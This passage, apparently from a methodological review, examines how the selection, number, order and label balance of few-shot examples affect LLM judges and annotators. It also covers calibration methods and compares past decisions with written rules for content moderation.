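Ul Haq and colleagues tested pool size on the job advertisements with GPT-4o-mini. When the pool held 30% of the training sentences (about 920), retrieval beat random selection by an average of 3.6 points over the three numbers of examples. When it held 10% (about 310), the average lead was only 0.4 points. The comparison is slightly confounded, because a smaller pool leaves more sentences for training RoBERTa, which probably helped both methods. Even so, retrieval did about as well with the large pool as with the small one, while random selection did noticeably worse with the large pool.

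The number of examples differs too. With 25 retrieved sentences in the prompt, the other 24 can offset one misleading neighbour, but with a single retrieved passage, a neighbour with the wrong label is the model's only example.

Similarity search may also find examples that share a topic with the new passage but not its category. One reviewer in the peer-review collection complained that a paper "is done on German data only". A search by shared words will find other passages about German data, but the category depends on the kind of complaint, which could equally be made about a paper on Finnish. The embedding search in that study used GPT-2 XL, which was trained to predict text rather than to place related texts together, so two passages about the same language may look much closer than two that describe the same fault.

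Relevance judgements for search engines support this explanation. Saha and colleagues report that McKechnie and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing examples for this task with one Llama model. They advised using many examples and taking them from the same query as the document to be judged. Documents judged for the same query share a standard of relevance, even though they may have few words in common. An example from another query shows what a judgement looks like but gives little information about that standard. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) similarly criticises ordinary few-shot prompts for treating each query and document as an isolated pair and never spelling out what relevance means.

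For a forum, the equivalent might be a decision from the same thread, or one made under the same rule, even if the comment is about a different plant. However, Saha and colleagues considered same-query examples impractical for a large set of queries, because each new query would need its own human judgements before the model could start. They used randomly chosen examples in their first experiments instead.

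It is also unclear how well a set of examples chosen for one model works for another. On the 2010 queries, Saha and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did best with examples from longer articles, with an F1 of 0.53 against 0.51 for very short articles, whereas GPT-4.1-mini did best with the very short ones, 0.62 against 0.60. These averages weight each query equally. When each article is weighted equally instead, both models do best with the short ones. The differences are too small to justify maintaining a separate set for each model, but they are a reason to rerun a comparison after switching models.

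### How many examples?

The most useful recent evidence on how many examples to show comes from Omar and colleagues, because they tested current models on tasks where human labels are the standard. They take three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and measure agreement among the three labels before and after. They use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for more than two raters. A model passes if they can conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

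One experiment varied the number of randomly chosen examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. In most cases the results changed little beyond three to five examples, and only four verdicts changed after the fifth example. The exceptions were mainly on EPIC, a collection of texts labelled for irony, and SOMOS, in which people rate synthetic speech. Two Gemini models kept improving on SOMOS up to fifteen examples.

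That improvement is hard to interpret, because the people who rated the speech barely agreed with each other (alpha = 0.05). In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random passed the test 6% to 12% of the time when human agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and much more often when it was lower. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which EPIC just reaches.

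In their main experiments they used five examples. Across 201 combinations of model and dataset, this gave a pass rate of 35.3%, compared with 37.3% for no examples. On that measure the examples achieved nothing, but pass rates hide some large changes in agreement. The table shows the agreement of two people and a model on two datasets where no model passed:

| Model | Hate speech, no examples | Hate speech, 5 examples | Loneliness, no examples | Loneliness, 5 examples |
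|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Three people, no model | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With five examples, all eleven text models moved closer to the human annotators on the loneliness data, often by a lot. On hate speech, agreement rose for all six open models and stayed roughly the same for the five commercial ones. But on MultiPref, which records people's preferences between model responses, agreement fell for eight of the eleven. So five random examples can bring even a current commercial model closer to people's judgements, but the effect depends heavily on the task. There was no corrupted-label control, so we can't tell how much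 of the gain came from the labels.

Other results also show the gains shrinking as examples are added. In the entity study, GPT-4o-mini's labels for CoNLL-2003 gave an F1 of 71.7 without examples and 89.0 with 25 retrieved ones, but only 89.7 with 75. The same increase from 25 to 75 helped more on the harder job advertisements, where F1 rose from 30.9 to 34.1. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* also notes that adding examples indefinitely doesn't necessarily help a relevance judge, because models have limited capacity to attend to long prompts.

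McKechnie and colleagues' advice to use many examples may not conflict with this, because their examples came from the same query as the document being judged. Random examples may stop helping once they have shown the answer format and roughly how people use the labels, but each further document from the same query can still reveal something about what that user wanted.

The number of examples can vary between items. Parry, Ganguly and Chandra (2024) proposed choosing it based on the labelled cases most similar to the new item, with methods that search engines use to predict how well a query will work. For example, if the ten most similar comments were all removed, showing two of them is probably enough. If five were kept and five removed, the model may need more examples to learn what separates the two groups. This is still a proposal, though, and using five examples for every item is a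 reasonable starting point.

### Does the order matter?

The order of the examples mattered a great deal for early models. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Yao Lu and colleagues (2022) rearranged the same few examples and found that some orders gave nearly the best results then known, while others did no better than guessing. This was true of larger models too, and an order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another.

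They also proposed a way to find good orders without more labelled data. The language model generates artificial test inputs, and software runs every candidate order on them and selects those that produce the most varied answers. Variety is measured by entropy, which for two labels is 1 bit if the model gives each half the time, and about 0.29 bits if it gives one of them 95% of the time. A bad order often makes a model give the same answer to almost everything, so avoiding low entropy brought a relative improvement of 13% on average across eleven classification tasks. The method would be risky for a moderator, however. If only 3% of comments deserve removal, a model that removes half of them has the highest possible entropy, but nearly all its removals are wrong.

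Order mattered much less in the retrieval experiments of Jiachang Liu and colleagues. Putting the most similar example last, next to the new item, worked slightly better on some datasets and slightly worse on others. On general-knowledge questions, order made little difference compared with choosing similar examples.

There is less recent evidence. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) still lists the position of examples among the weaknesses of few-shot relevance judges, but it cites a 2024 study for this. It is probably unsafe to assume either that current models no longer have the problem or that they have it as badly as GPT-3 did. An easy way to check is to run the same 100 comments with the examples in three or four different orders and count how many decisions change. If ten change, a three-point rise in the score after someone swapped an example may be due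 only to the new arrangement.

### Which cases should experts label first?

All these methods assume a pool of expert decisions, and each decision on a clinical note or legal file takes a specialist's time. Vote-k has specialists label texts that resemble many others, so that most new items will be similar to a labelled one. It suits an organisation that has nothing labelled yet, but is less suited to finding rare violations, which resemble few other texts. For those, searching among texts similar to known violations makes more sense, since Majumdar and colleagues found unsafe posts about thirteen times as often there as in a random sample.

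The other main approach is to start with the cases that the model is unsure about. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to build test collections for search engines. A language model first estimates the probability that each document is relevant. If it gives three documents probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.08, a human assessor judges the second one first, because that judgement is the most likely to change the outcome. The human judgements then train a small statistical model, which corrects the language model's estimates for the documents nobody has judged. Takehi and colleagues report that this method beats existing ones at almost any budget.

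Their human labels correct the model's outputs and don't go into a prompt, so the result doesn't prove that uncertain cases make good examples. It still seems likely, because a borderline decision can distinguish between two readings of a rule that agree on all the easy cases. But a model can be confidently wrong about a local rule, and selecting the cases it is unsure about won't reveal that mistake. It can also be unsure because the comment is a reply to something it can't see, and a label on such a comment teaches it very little.

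Experts also tend to disagree about borderline cases, so it is worth having two of them label each case independently and using only the ones they agree on, at least until they have discussed the rest. A written reason for each label might help the next expert too, but it belongs in the codebook.

Short, clear examples are also useful because they quickly explain what a category is, and borderline ones can then show where it ends. Purkayastha and colleagues gave their human annotators an example of each kind of lazy thinking, choosing the shortest passages after comparing several selection methods. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, rose from 0.38 to 0.52. In a second group, who had not helped write the guidelines, it rose from 0.36 to 0.48. The annotated passages differed between rounds, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

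Most of the labelling budget should probably go on testing rather than on examples. Five examples need five decisions, or ten if two experts label each. Omar and colleagues found that their test often needs about 100 items, each with at least three human labels, which comes to about 300 decisions or more. Those items should be a random sample of what the judge will see, because testing only borderline cases would make the judge look much worse than it usually is. They also have to stay out of the example pool, or retrieval may put the answer to a test item in the model's prompt.

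## How can examples make a model too lenient or too strict?

A model judging comments on the gardening forum has to tell hostile comments from harmless ones and decide how hostile a comment must be to be removed. Examples can change that threshold without making the model any better at telling the comments apart.

Suppose a model gives three hostile comments probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 for "remove", and three harmless ones 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20. Every hostile comment ranks above every harmless one, but the model removes any comment with a probability above 0.5, so it also removes two harmless comments. If a different set of examples lowers all six probabilities by 0.15, the ranking stays the same and all six decisions are right. If the examples lower them by 0.20 instead, the third hostile comment falls to 0.50 and the model no longer removes it.

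Counting wrong removals and wrong acceptances separately helps show how examples have changed a model's judgements. If only the model's threshold for removal moves, one count falls and the other rises or stays the same, whereas both can fall if the model gets better at telling the cases apart.

### Copying the labels in the prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's unreliability to the labels on its examples. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of the model four labelled film reviews as examples, then tested it on reviews that were half positive and half negative. When most of the examples were positive, the model heavily favoured "Positive", a tendency they called majority-label bias.

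The model also favoured labels near the end of the prompt, a tendency called recency bias. When the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the new reviews "Negative", so the last label had more influence than the majority label. This bias helps explain why the order of examples affected early models. With one set of four reviews, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending only on their order.

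Adding a single labelled example reduced the small model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9% on a task with 14 topics. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops happened because the model often repeated the label in that example.

With one of the film-review prompts, the model gave "Positive" a high probability for too many reviews, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. With a cut-off of 0.68, it would have been right 94% of the time, which shows that it could already tell positive reviews from negative ones and that 0.5 was too low.

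### A judge that accepted 86% of the answers

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether a modern judge has the same weakness. One model answered questions about short videos. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, had no access to the videos. It compared each answer with a reference answer and gave whichever verdict, "Yes" or "No", had the higher probability. Its prompt contained four solved cases, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict.

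The researchers used 200 answers from each of two collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's examples, so a better or worse answering model can't explain any change in the verdicts. Two people also judged every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements, which affected 30 answers in one collection and 28 in the other. The resulting human consensus accepted 56.5% of the answers on NExT-QA and 63.5% on MSVD-QA. The table shows the judge's acceptance rate and how many of its verdicts differed from that consensus:

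| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA, accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | MSVD-QA, accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 |

With the accept-heavy set, the judge made 73 errors on NExT-QA, within the range of 63 to 82 for the other sets, but nearly all of them were wrong acceptances. The judge accepted 94% of the answers that people had accepted, compared with 63% to 73% with the other sets. It also accepted 76% of the answers that people had rejected, compared with 38% to 46%. One would expect this if the judge's threshold for accepting an answer had dropped while its ability to tell good answers from bad had stayed about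 the same.

Researchers often report a judge's acceptance rate as the accuracy of the system it judges, so a lenient judge makes that system look better. On the full NExT-QA test set, the video model's measured accuracy was 82.2% with the accept-heavy examples and averaged 55.4% with the other three sets. The video model also saw the examples in those full runs, so some of its answers may have changed. Anyone who picks examples to illustrate good answers could easily end up with an accept-heavy set by accident.

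### Does the bias only work in one direction?

The reject-heavy set did not make the judge stricter. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that, within the range they tested, unbalanced examples can raise a judge's acceptance rate but not lower it. They suggest that the judge is already biased towards "Yes", so accept-heavy examples add to this bias while reject-heavy ones must first cancel it.

The explanation is plausible, but the NExT-QA results give it little support. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the human judges did, so it showed no bias towards acceptance. The researchers also did not record the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", which would have tested the explanation directly.

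The larger problem is that the accept-heavy and reject-heavy conditions had only one set of examples each. The accept-heavy set also had a different mix of topics, with two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about order and two about causes. Something other than the balance of verdicts in the four accept-heavy examples, such as a "Yes" on a very loose match, could have made the judge lenient.

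Ahmad and colleagues argue that topic is unlikely to matter this much, because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between kinds of question. They also point out that runs with a single "Yes" example averaged 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA than runs with a single "No" example. But each average covers only two examples, and on NExT-QA one of the "Yes" examples gave a slightly lower score than one of the "No" examples. Testing several accept-heavy sets with the same topic mix would be much better. Using more than one judge would also help, since examples may affect a model with 8 billion parameters more than a large one.

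### The luck of the draw

The runs with a single example also show how much measured accuracy can depend on the choice of example. The researchers tried five on the full NExT-QA test set. The best raised measured accuracy from 55.1% without examples to 71.2%, while another lowered it to 53.1%. If they had tried only the best one, they could have reported a large improvement.

Over the five draws, the average gain was 5.9 points, and the scores had a standard deviation of 6.8. The standard error is about 3.0, so the average gain is just under two standard errors from zero. With only five draws, that isn't statistically significant (p = 0.126). On MSVD-QA, the average score was about 3 points lower than with no example.

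Ahmad and colleagues recommend testing at least four draws and reporting the mean and standard deviation, along with a score for the same prompt without examples. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. Putting more examples in each prompt can also help. With four examples, the NExT-QA scores ranged only from 53.6% to 57.9% after the researchers excluded the accept-heavy set. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the draws share, so the mean score from five accept-heavy sets would be precise but still inflated.

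### When examples make a judge stricter

Examples can make an overly lenient judge stricter. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-generated charts, measures specificity, the share of faulty items that a judge rejects. On a chart-editing task, four examples raised specificity from 64.0% to 84.3% for Gemini-3-Pro and from 69.6% to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Two open models gained about 4 points each, and a third didn't improve. Higher specificity alone doesn't show that the judges got better, because a judge that rejected everything would score 100%.

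Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of error in *UDHRBench*. They wrote 1,124 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, collected answers from four chatbots, and labelled each answer by whether it respected those rights. One question asks whether the state may accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. Answering yes because the prisoner consents counts as misaligned, since consent can't justify such experiments under international law.

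Four models then judged the answers that the annotators had labelled clearly aligned or clearly misaligned. The few-shot prompt added two aligned and two misaligned examples to a detailed instruction. The table shows how often each judge disagreed with the annotators:

| Judge | Aligned answers flagged, no examples | Aligned answers flagged, 4 examples | Misaligned answers missed, no examples | Misaligned answers missed, 4 examples |
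|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 252 | 215 | 112 | 129 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 153 | 135 | 229 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 195 | 145 | 198 | 206 |
| Fanar | 16 | 48 | 318 | 224 |

The first three judges became a little more lenient, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Fanar, a Qatari model, became much stricter. Its recall rose from 0.26 to 0.45, while its precision fell from 0.87 to 0.79. Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples seem to have changed how strictly the models judged answers but did not improve their detection of misaligned ones.

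The figures mostly support them. Gemini may be an exception, as it had 50 fewer false alarms and only 8 more misses, which could mean that it also got slightly better at telling the answers apart. Fanar's results are harder to compare with the others because its safety filter blocked it from judging about a third of the answers, and not exactly the same ones each time.

Majority-label bias doesn't explain the first three rows. Half of the examples were misaligned, compared with about a third of the test answers. A judge that copied the proportion would therefore have flagged more answers, but all three flagged fewer. The content of the examples may have mattered more. One example with each label was a borderline answer that the annotators had originally called partially aligned, so the prompt included a flawed answer labelled "aligned".

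The researchers also gave the judges 711 other borderline answers. They scored each judge by subtracting the percentage of answers it called misaligned from the percentage it called aligned, so a positive score means a lenient judge. Without examples, the scores ran from −24.6 for GPT-4o-mini to +81.6 for Fanar. With the same four examples given to each judge, they ran from −17.9 to +52.2, and the four judges stayed in the same order. The examples brought the judges closer together but left a gap of about 70 points, so a set of examples that gives one model the right strictness may not suit another.

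Current reasoning models can also differ in leniency when their accuracy is almost the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten of these models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the correct answers to difficult exam questions and had them mark 600 responses. They defined leniency as the share of a judge's errors that came from accepting a wrong answer. Detailed prompts reduced this share by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models could change it by up to 56.1. But the judges were right 96.5% of the time, so they made only about 21 errors in 600, and the detailed prompts changed roughly six of those. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of examples from that of instructions, because the detailed prompts added both.

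### Balancing the labels

The easiest precaution is to use equal numbers of examples for each answer and to alternate them, so that the prompt doesn't end with several examples of the same answer. This makes sense when the answers are about equally common, as they were in the video study.

The right balance of examples is less clear when one answer is rare. If moderators remove 3% of comments, a prompt with two removals out of four examples suggests a far higher rate. A prompt that matched the true rate would need at least 33 examples to include one removal, and a model given only a few "keep" examples might never learn what to remove. It is probably better to include enough removals to show the rule, then check the model's removal rate on a random sample of comments. If the model removes 10% where people would remove 3%, its threshold for removal needs to be raised, which calibration can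 do without changing the examples.

### Correcting for an empty input

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed, measures how far a prompt tilts the model before it has seen a real case. Someone runs the full prompt with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". A neutral judge would give "yes" and "no" 0.5 each. Suppose this one gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3. For every real item, the software divides each label's probability by the one from the empty input and rescales the results to add up to one. An item with 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" becomes

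yes: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857

no: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333

p(yes) = 0.857 / (0.857 + 1.333) = 0.39

The verdict changes from "yes" to "no". With two labels, this is the same as moving the cut-off for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7, so the ranking of the items doesn't change.

Zhao and colleagues calibrated the model using its average probabilities across three different empty inputs. With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, where accuracy was already 93.6%, the gain was less than a percentage point.

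The method relies on the empty input being neutral, and sometimes it isn't. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Batch Calibration* on a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards "yes" for a reason unrelated to the examples. Correcting for that lean reduced the accuracy of one of Google's PaLM 2 models from 81.2% to 56.9%.

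The judge in the video study could have the same problem, because it compares an answer with a reference, and two copies of "N/A" match perfectly. Ahmad and colleagues recommend calibration as a remedy but did not test it. On a forum, an empty comment is harmless, so "keep" might be the right answer.

### Correcting with real items

Batch calibration avoids the empty input by using the real cases. The software averages the model's score for each label over a batch of items, then subtracts that average from each item's score:

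calibrated score = score for this item − average score over the batch

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, and the label with the highest calibrated score is chosen. If "yes" scores highly for almost everything, its average is high too, and subtracting that average removes the advantage. Batch calibration needs no human labels, and Zhou and colleagues found that it worked well with about ten items. Over 13 tasks, with one example per label in the prompt, it raised the smaller PaLM 2 model's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4% and the larger one's from 75.2% to 81.1%. Contextual calibration raised the larger model's average to 77.8% but lowered the smaller one's to 62.4%. Batch calibration also produced the gain in agreement on autism scores that Lin and colleagues found in a test that used no examples.

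However, the average can't show whether "yes" scores highly because of the prompt or because most of the items deserve it. This matters a lot for moderation. Suppose a judge scores 100 comments, 3 of which are hostile. Its score for "remove" minus its score for "keep" is +4 for each hostile comment and is spread evenly between −6 and −2 for the harmless ones. Without calibration, the judge removes every comment above zero and gets all 100 right. Calibration moves the threshold to the average difference, −3.76, so the judge also removes about 43 harmless comments.

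Zhou and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, which multiplies the average by a strength before subtracting it. A strength of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and 1 applies the full correction. Users try several values on labelled cases and keep the best. In their tests, this version added only about one point of accuracy on average. For rare violations, though, it could prevent the failure above, because the best strength would be at or near 0.

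### Translating the model's labels into the experts'

Contextual and batch calibration need the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, use only the judge's final labels. They collect some cases that both the model and people have labelled, and learn a linear map from one set of labels to the other. They write each label as a row with a 1 for the chosen label and 0 for all the others, stack the model's rows into a table Z and the human rows into a table Y, and look for the table of weights W that minimises

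‖ZW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first part measures how far the translated labels are from the human ones. The second keeps the weights small, but λ is only a millionth, so it barely matters. Because every item has exactly one model label, the solution comes down to counting:

W[a, b] ≈ items the model labelled a and people labelled b / items the model labelled a

The software then replaces each model label with the human label that has the largest weight, which is the one people most often gave to the same items. In a task about medical conversations, the models tended to answer "non-serious" where a nurse had often answered "not medical". Learning this replacement raised agreement from between 5% and 11% to as much as 80%.

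Across 29 tasks and three models, van den Burg and colleagues report an average improvement of 142%. When they instead showed the models one human-labelled example per category, agreement changed little, rising by 0.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.14 for Mixtral 8x7B and falling by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B.

The 142% is a relative gain, while the figures for examples are in percentage points, so they can't be compared directly. A rise from 4.5% to 79.7% on one task counts as a relative gain of more than 1,600%. For Claude, the paper's results give an average gain of about 10 percentage points from the map and 0.8 from the examples. Two tasks with very low starting scores account for about half of those 10 points. The map still did better, but it was trained on up to 100 labelled cases, while the prompt had one per category.

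A lookup table that translates almost everything into the most common label can also have misleadingly high accuracy. When Lin and colleagues tried essentially the same kind of table on their autism scores, it lowered kappa but raised exact matches with the clinicians from 37% to 49%.

A lookup table also can't make a yes-or-no judge slightly stricter. It can only keep the verdicts, swap them, or give every item the same one, because it treats all items that got a "yes" alike. A judge that scores each item from 1 to 10 lets the table make finer distinctions. If people usually reject answers that the judge scores 6 or lower, the table can translate those scores into "no" and the higher ones into "yes". The method allows the model and the people to use different scales, although van den Burg and colleagues mainly tested it with the same labels for both.

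## Do past decisions steer a model better than written rules?

Calibration can stop a judge from removing too many comments, but it can't teach the judge what the moderators mean by "hostile". The moderators can convey that by writing a rule or by giving the judge examples of their past decisions. Several recent studies have compared these two approaches, and their results differ.

### Knowing more than one can tell

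The main argument for cases is that experts can often make judgements they can't put into a definition. The gardening moderator may spot a sneer at once but be unable to define how it differs from a friendly joke. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and people now call such knowledge tacit. Definitions also need interpreting. Two moderators may both support a ban on personal attacks but disagree about whether "typical rose people" is one. A past decision shows how a moderator judged an actual comment, whether or not anyone could have explained the judgement.

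Rules have other strengths. Members of the forum can read a rule before they post, argue that it is unfair, and get it changed. They can't easily do that with a pool of 1,000 decisions, since many different rules would fit the same decisions. A rule can also cover a case unlike any before it. If somebody posts a recipe for a homemade pesticide that would kill the neighbour's cat, the pool may contain nothing similar, but a ban on dangerous advice still applies. And a pool preserves the moderators' mistakes and outdated decisions along with their expertise.

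In some legal systems, judges apply general laws first, and where those are vague, incomplete or in conflict, they compare the new case with earlier ones. Whether this would work for a language model depends on how much the experts' decisions contain that their written rules leave out, and on whether the model can infer it from those decisions.

### A vote among precedents

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, built a method on the legal model. It has three steps:

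1. The software retrieves the 15 past cases whose embeddings are most similar to the new one's.
2. A language model receives the new case, one past case and the decision on that past case. It answers whether the past case should count in deciding the new one. The software repeats this in a separate call for each of the 15 cases.
3. The software takes the cases that the model accepted as precedents and adopts their most common decision. If there is a tie, the precedent closest to the new case settles it.

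Suppose the model accepts five of the 15 past comments as precedents for the comment about July pruning. If the moderator removed three of those five and kept two, the software removes the July comment, and no one asks the model whether that comment should stay.

In ordinary few-shot prompting the model makes the decision itself, but here the precedents are binding. The model still has some influence because the past decision is in its input when it judges relevance. It could therefore rate a precedent as more relevant when the outcome matches the one it would have chosen.

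Chen and Zhang compared this method with written rules for five groups, using GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Three were Reddit communities, where the model had to reproduce moderators' decisions to keep or remove comments. One of these was r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. The other two groups had rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Both had seen toxic content online, but only one had been a target of it. For these two groups, the correct answer was the group's average rating of the post, rounded to a whole number.

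With written rules, the model received each Reddit community's published guidelines, or a list of signs of toxicity, and made its own decision. Chen and Zhang also ran both methods with 95 people in place of the model. The people who worked with cases marked the precedents and then gave a decision of their own, which didn't have to follow them. The table shows how much accuracy rose compared with written rules, in percentage points:

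| Group | Model, binding precedents | People, binding precedents | People, cases as examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, not targeted | +23.6 | +16.7 | not significant |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | +20.8 | +19.1 | not significant |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.9 | +23.3 | not significant |
| r/Games | +32.9 | +16.0 | not significant |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +10.6 (not significant) | +3.3 (not significant) | +20.0 |

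The model's gains in the first four groups are large. Chen and Zhang suggest that r/AmItheAsshole differs because its moderators are lenient, even about ambiguous comments, such as stories that may be made up. If moderators keep most doubtful comments, precedents have less to clarify.

The last column suggests that the binding vote mattered. In four groups, people who had just read 15 relevant decisions and could decide freely did not significantly beat people who had read the rules. They did when the software replaced their decisions with the vote of the precedents they had picked. Perhaps people are better at recognising a comparable case than at setting aside their own opinion of the new one. But Chen and Zhang compared the two versions only with the rules, not with each other. The order of the two versions was also reversed on r/AmItheAsshole, and the human test for r/Coronavirus covered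 only ten comments.

The researchers didn't test a model with the precedents directly in its prompt, because they couldn't fit them all into one prompt. The gains of 20.8 to 32.9 points are therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone pastes 15 moderated comments into a prompt and asks for a decision. Other researchers have fitted 300 solved questions into one prompt, so somebody could easily run that test now.

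### Were the rules good enough?

The two groups of toxicity raters had different standards, but the model got the same list of rules for both. The list didn't show that people who have been targets of abuse tend to give higher ratings, but the precedents did, because members of that group had supplied the ratings. Nobody wrote a rule such as "these raters score insults one point higher than most people do", which might have recovered part of the gain.

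The Reddit comparison is fairer, since a real moderator would probably paste the published guidelines into a prompt. But it shows only that past decisions worked better than the rules these communities had, which may be much worse than the rules they could have written.

It is also unclear how much the model's choice of precedents contributed. On the political texts that Mishra and colleagues studied, a simple vote among the retrieved labels did well without any language model. Chen and Zhang chart the same kind of vote but report no significance test against it. When Chen and Zhang varied the number of retrieved cases, accuracy was erratic with very few cases and usually levelled off as more were added, after three to five in some groups and later in r/Games.

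The method handles unprecedented cases badly. Retrieval always returns 15 cases, even if none of them resembles the new one. If the model rejects them all, the software uses the decision from the closest one. The pesticide recipe might then stay up because the moderator once kept a recipe for compost. A forum could fix this by sending such comments to a person or by applying the written rules to them.

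### When examples add almost nothing to a definition

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a much less favourable result for examples. Spangher, Ho and colleagues examined how much of a concept one model can pass to another in words. Their 1,270 concepts are criteria for judging texts such as jokes, stories, press releases and peer reviews. One criterion is whether a joke has a proper set-up and punchline.

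Their measure uses two models. The first, the transmitter, labels texts "yes" or "no" according to a prompt. The second, the receiver, is given 30 of the labelled texts without the prompt and writes a guess at the rule that produced the labels. The transmitter then applies this rule to new texts. If the receiver recovered the concept, the new labels should match the ones from the original prompt.

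Spangher and colleagues measure the match with mutual information, which is the amount that one set of labels reveals about the other, in bits:

I = Σ p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of texts that get label a under the original prompt and label b under the reconstructed rule, and the sum runs over the four combinations of "yes" and "no". Suppose each prompt labels half the texts "yes", and the labels agree on 75% of the texts. Each of the two agreeing combinations then has a share of 0.375, where chance would give 0.25, and each of the two disagreeing ones has 0.125:

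I = 2 × 0.375 × log₂(1.5) + 2 × 0.125 × log₂(0.5) = 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

Perfect agreement would give 1 bit, and unrelated labels would give 0. A rule that labels everything "no" would also get 0, even if its accuracy were high, because its labels give no information about the cases.

The researchers tested the effect of examples on 449 of the criteria. They gave the transmitter either a name and definition, or the same definition with four labelled texts, two "yes" and two "no". With the definition alone, recovery averaged 0.036 bits for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.043 bits for Llama-70B. The examples added 0.005 and 0.007 bits, respectively. If half the labels were "yes", Llama-70B's gain would correspond to agreement rising from about 62% to 63%. In the smallest models, the examples slightly reduced recovery.

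Even this small gain came partly from the examples making the model less strict, by showing that some texts qualify. Llama-70B answered "no" to every new text on 121 of the 449 criteria with the definition alone, and on 92 with four examples.

On 65 of the 449 criteria, recovery seemed to plateau at a low level however capable the models were. Many of these criteria depend on knowing a person or a community, such as whether a comedian has a distinctive voice. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed at least moderately on about three-quarters of those. Examples helped about as little with these criteria as with the others, though one might expect them to help most with concepts that people recognise but models can't put into words.

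### Whose labels were they?

The crucial difference from case law grounding is the source of the labels. The r/Games moderators' labels were real decisions, which could reflect something their guidelines omitted. In the recovery test, the transmitter labelled the example texts itself by following the definition. Those examples can only show the model how it already interpreted the definition, and they can't contain an expert's tacit knowledge because no expert took part.

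In a related experiment by Spangher and colleagues, the transmitter wrote its own four examples, two under a heading for texts that satisfy the criterion and two under a heading for texts that don't. Correct headings hardly changed recovery in the two models, but swapping the headings reduced it by about a third. So the models did use the labels, but correct labels gave them no new information.

Another version compares cases and rules head-on. After seeing the 30 labelled texts, the receiver either wrote a rule or passed on some of the texts, and the model that labelled the new texts saw nothing else. These are the average recoveries in bits:

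| What the receiver passed on | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| A written rule | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Four labelled texts | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| All 30 labelled texts | 0.028 | 0.036 |

A rule drawn from 30 cases was more useful than the 30 cases. However, the test favours rules because the labels came from a written prompt, so there was always a written rule to recover. That may not be true of a moderator's decisions.

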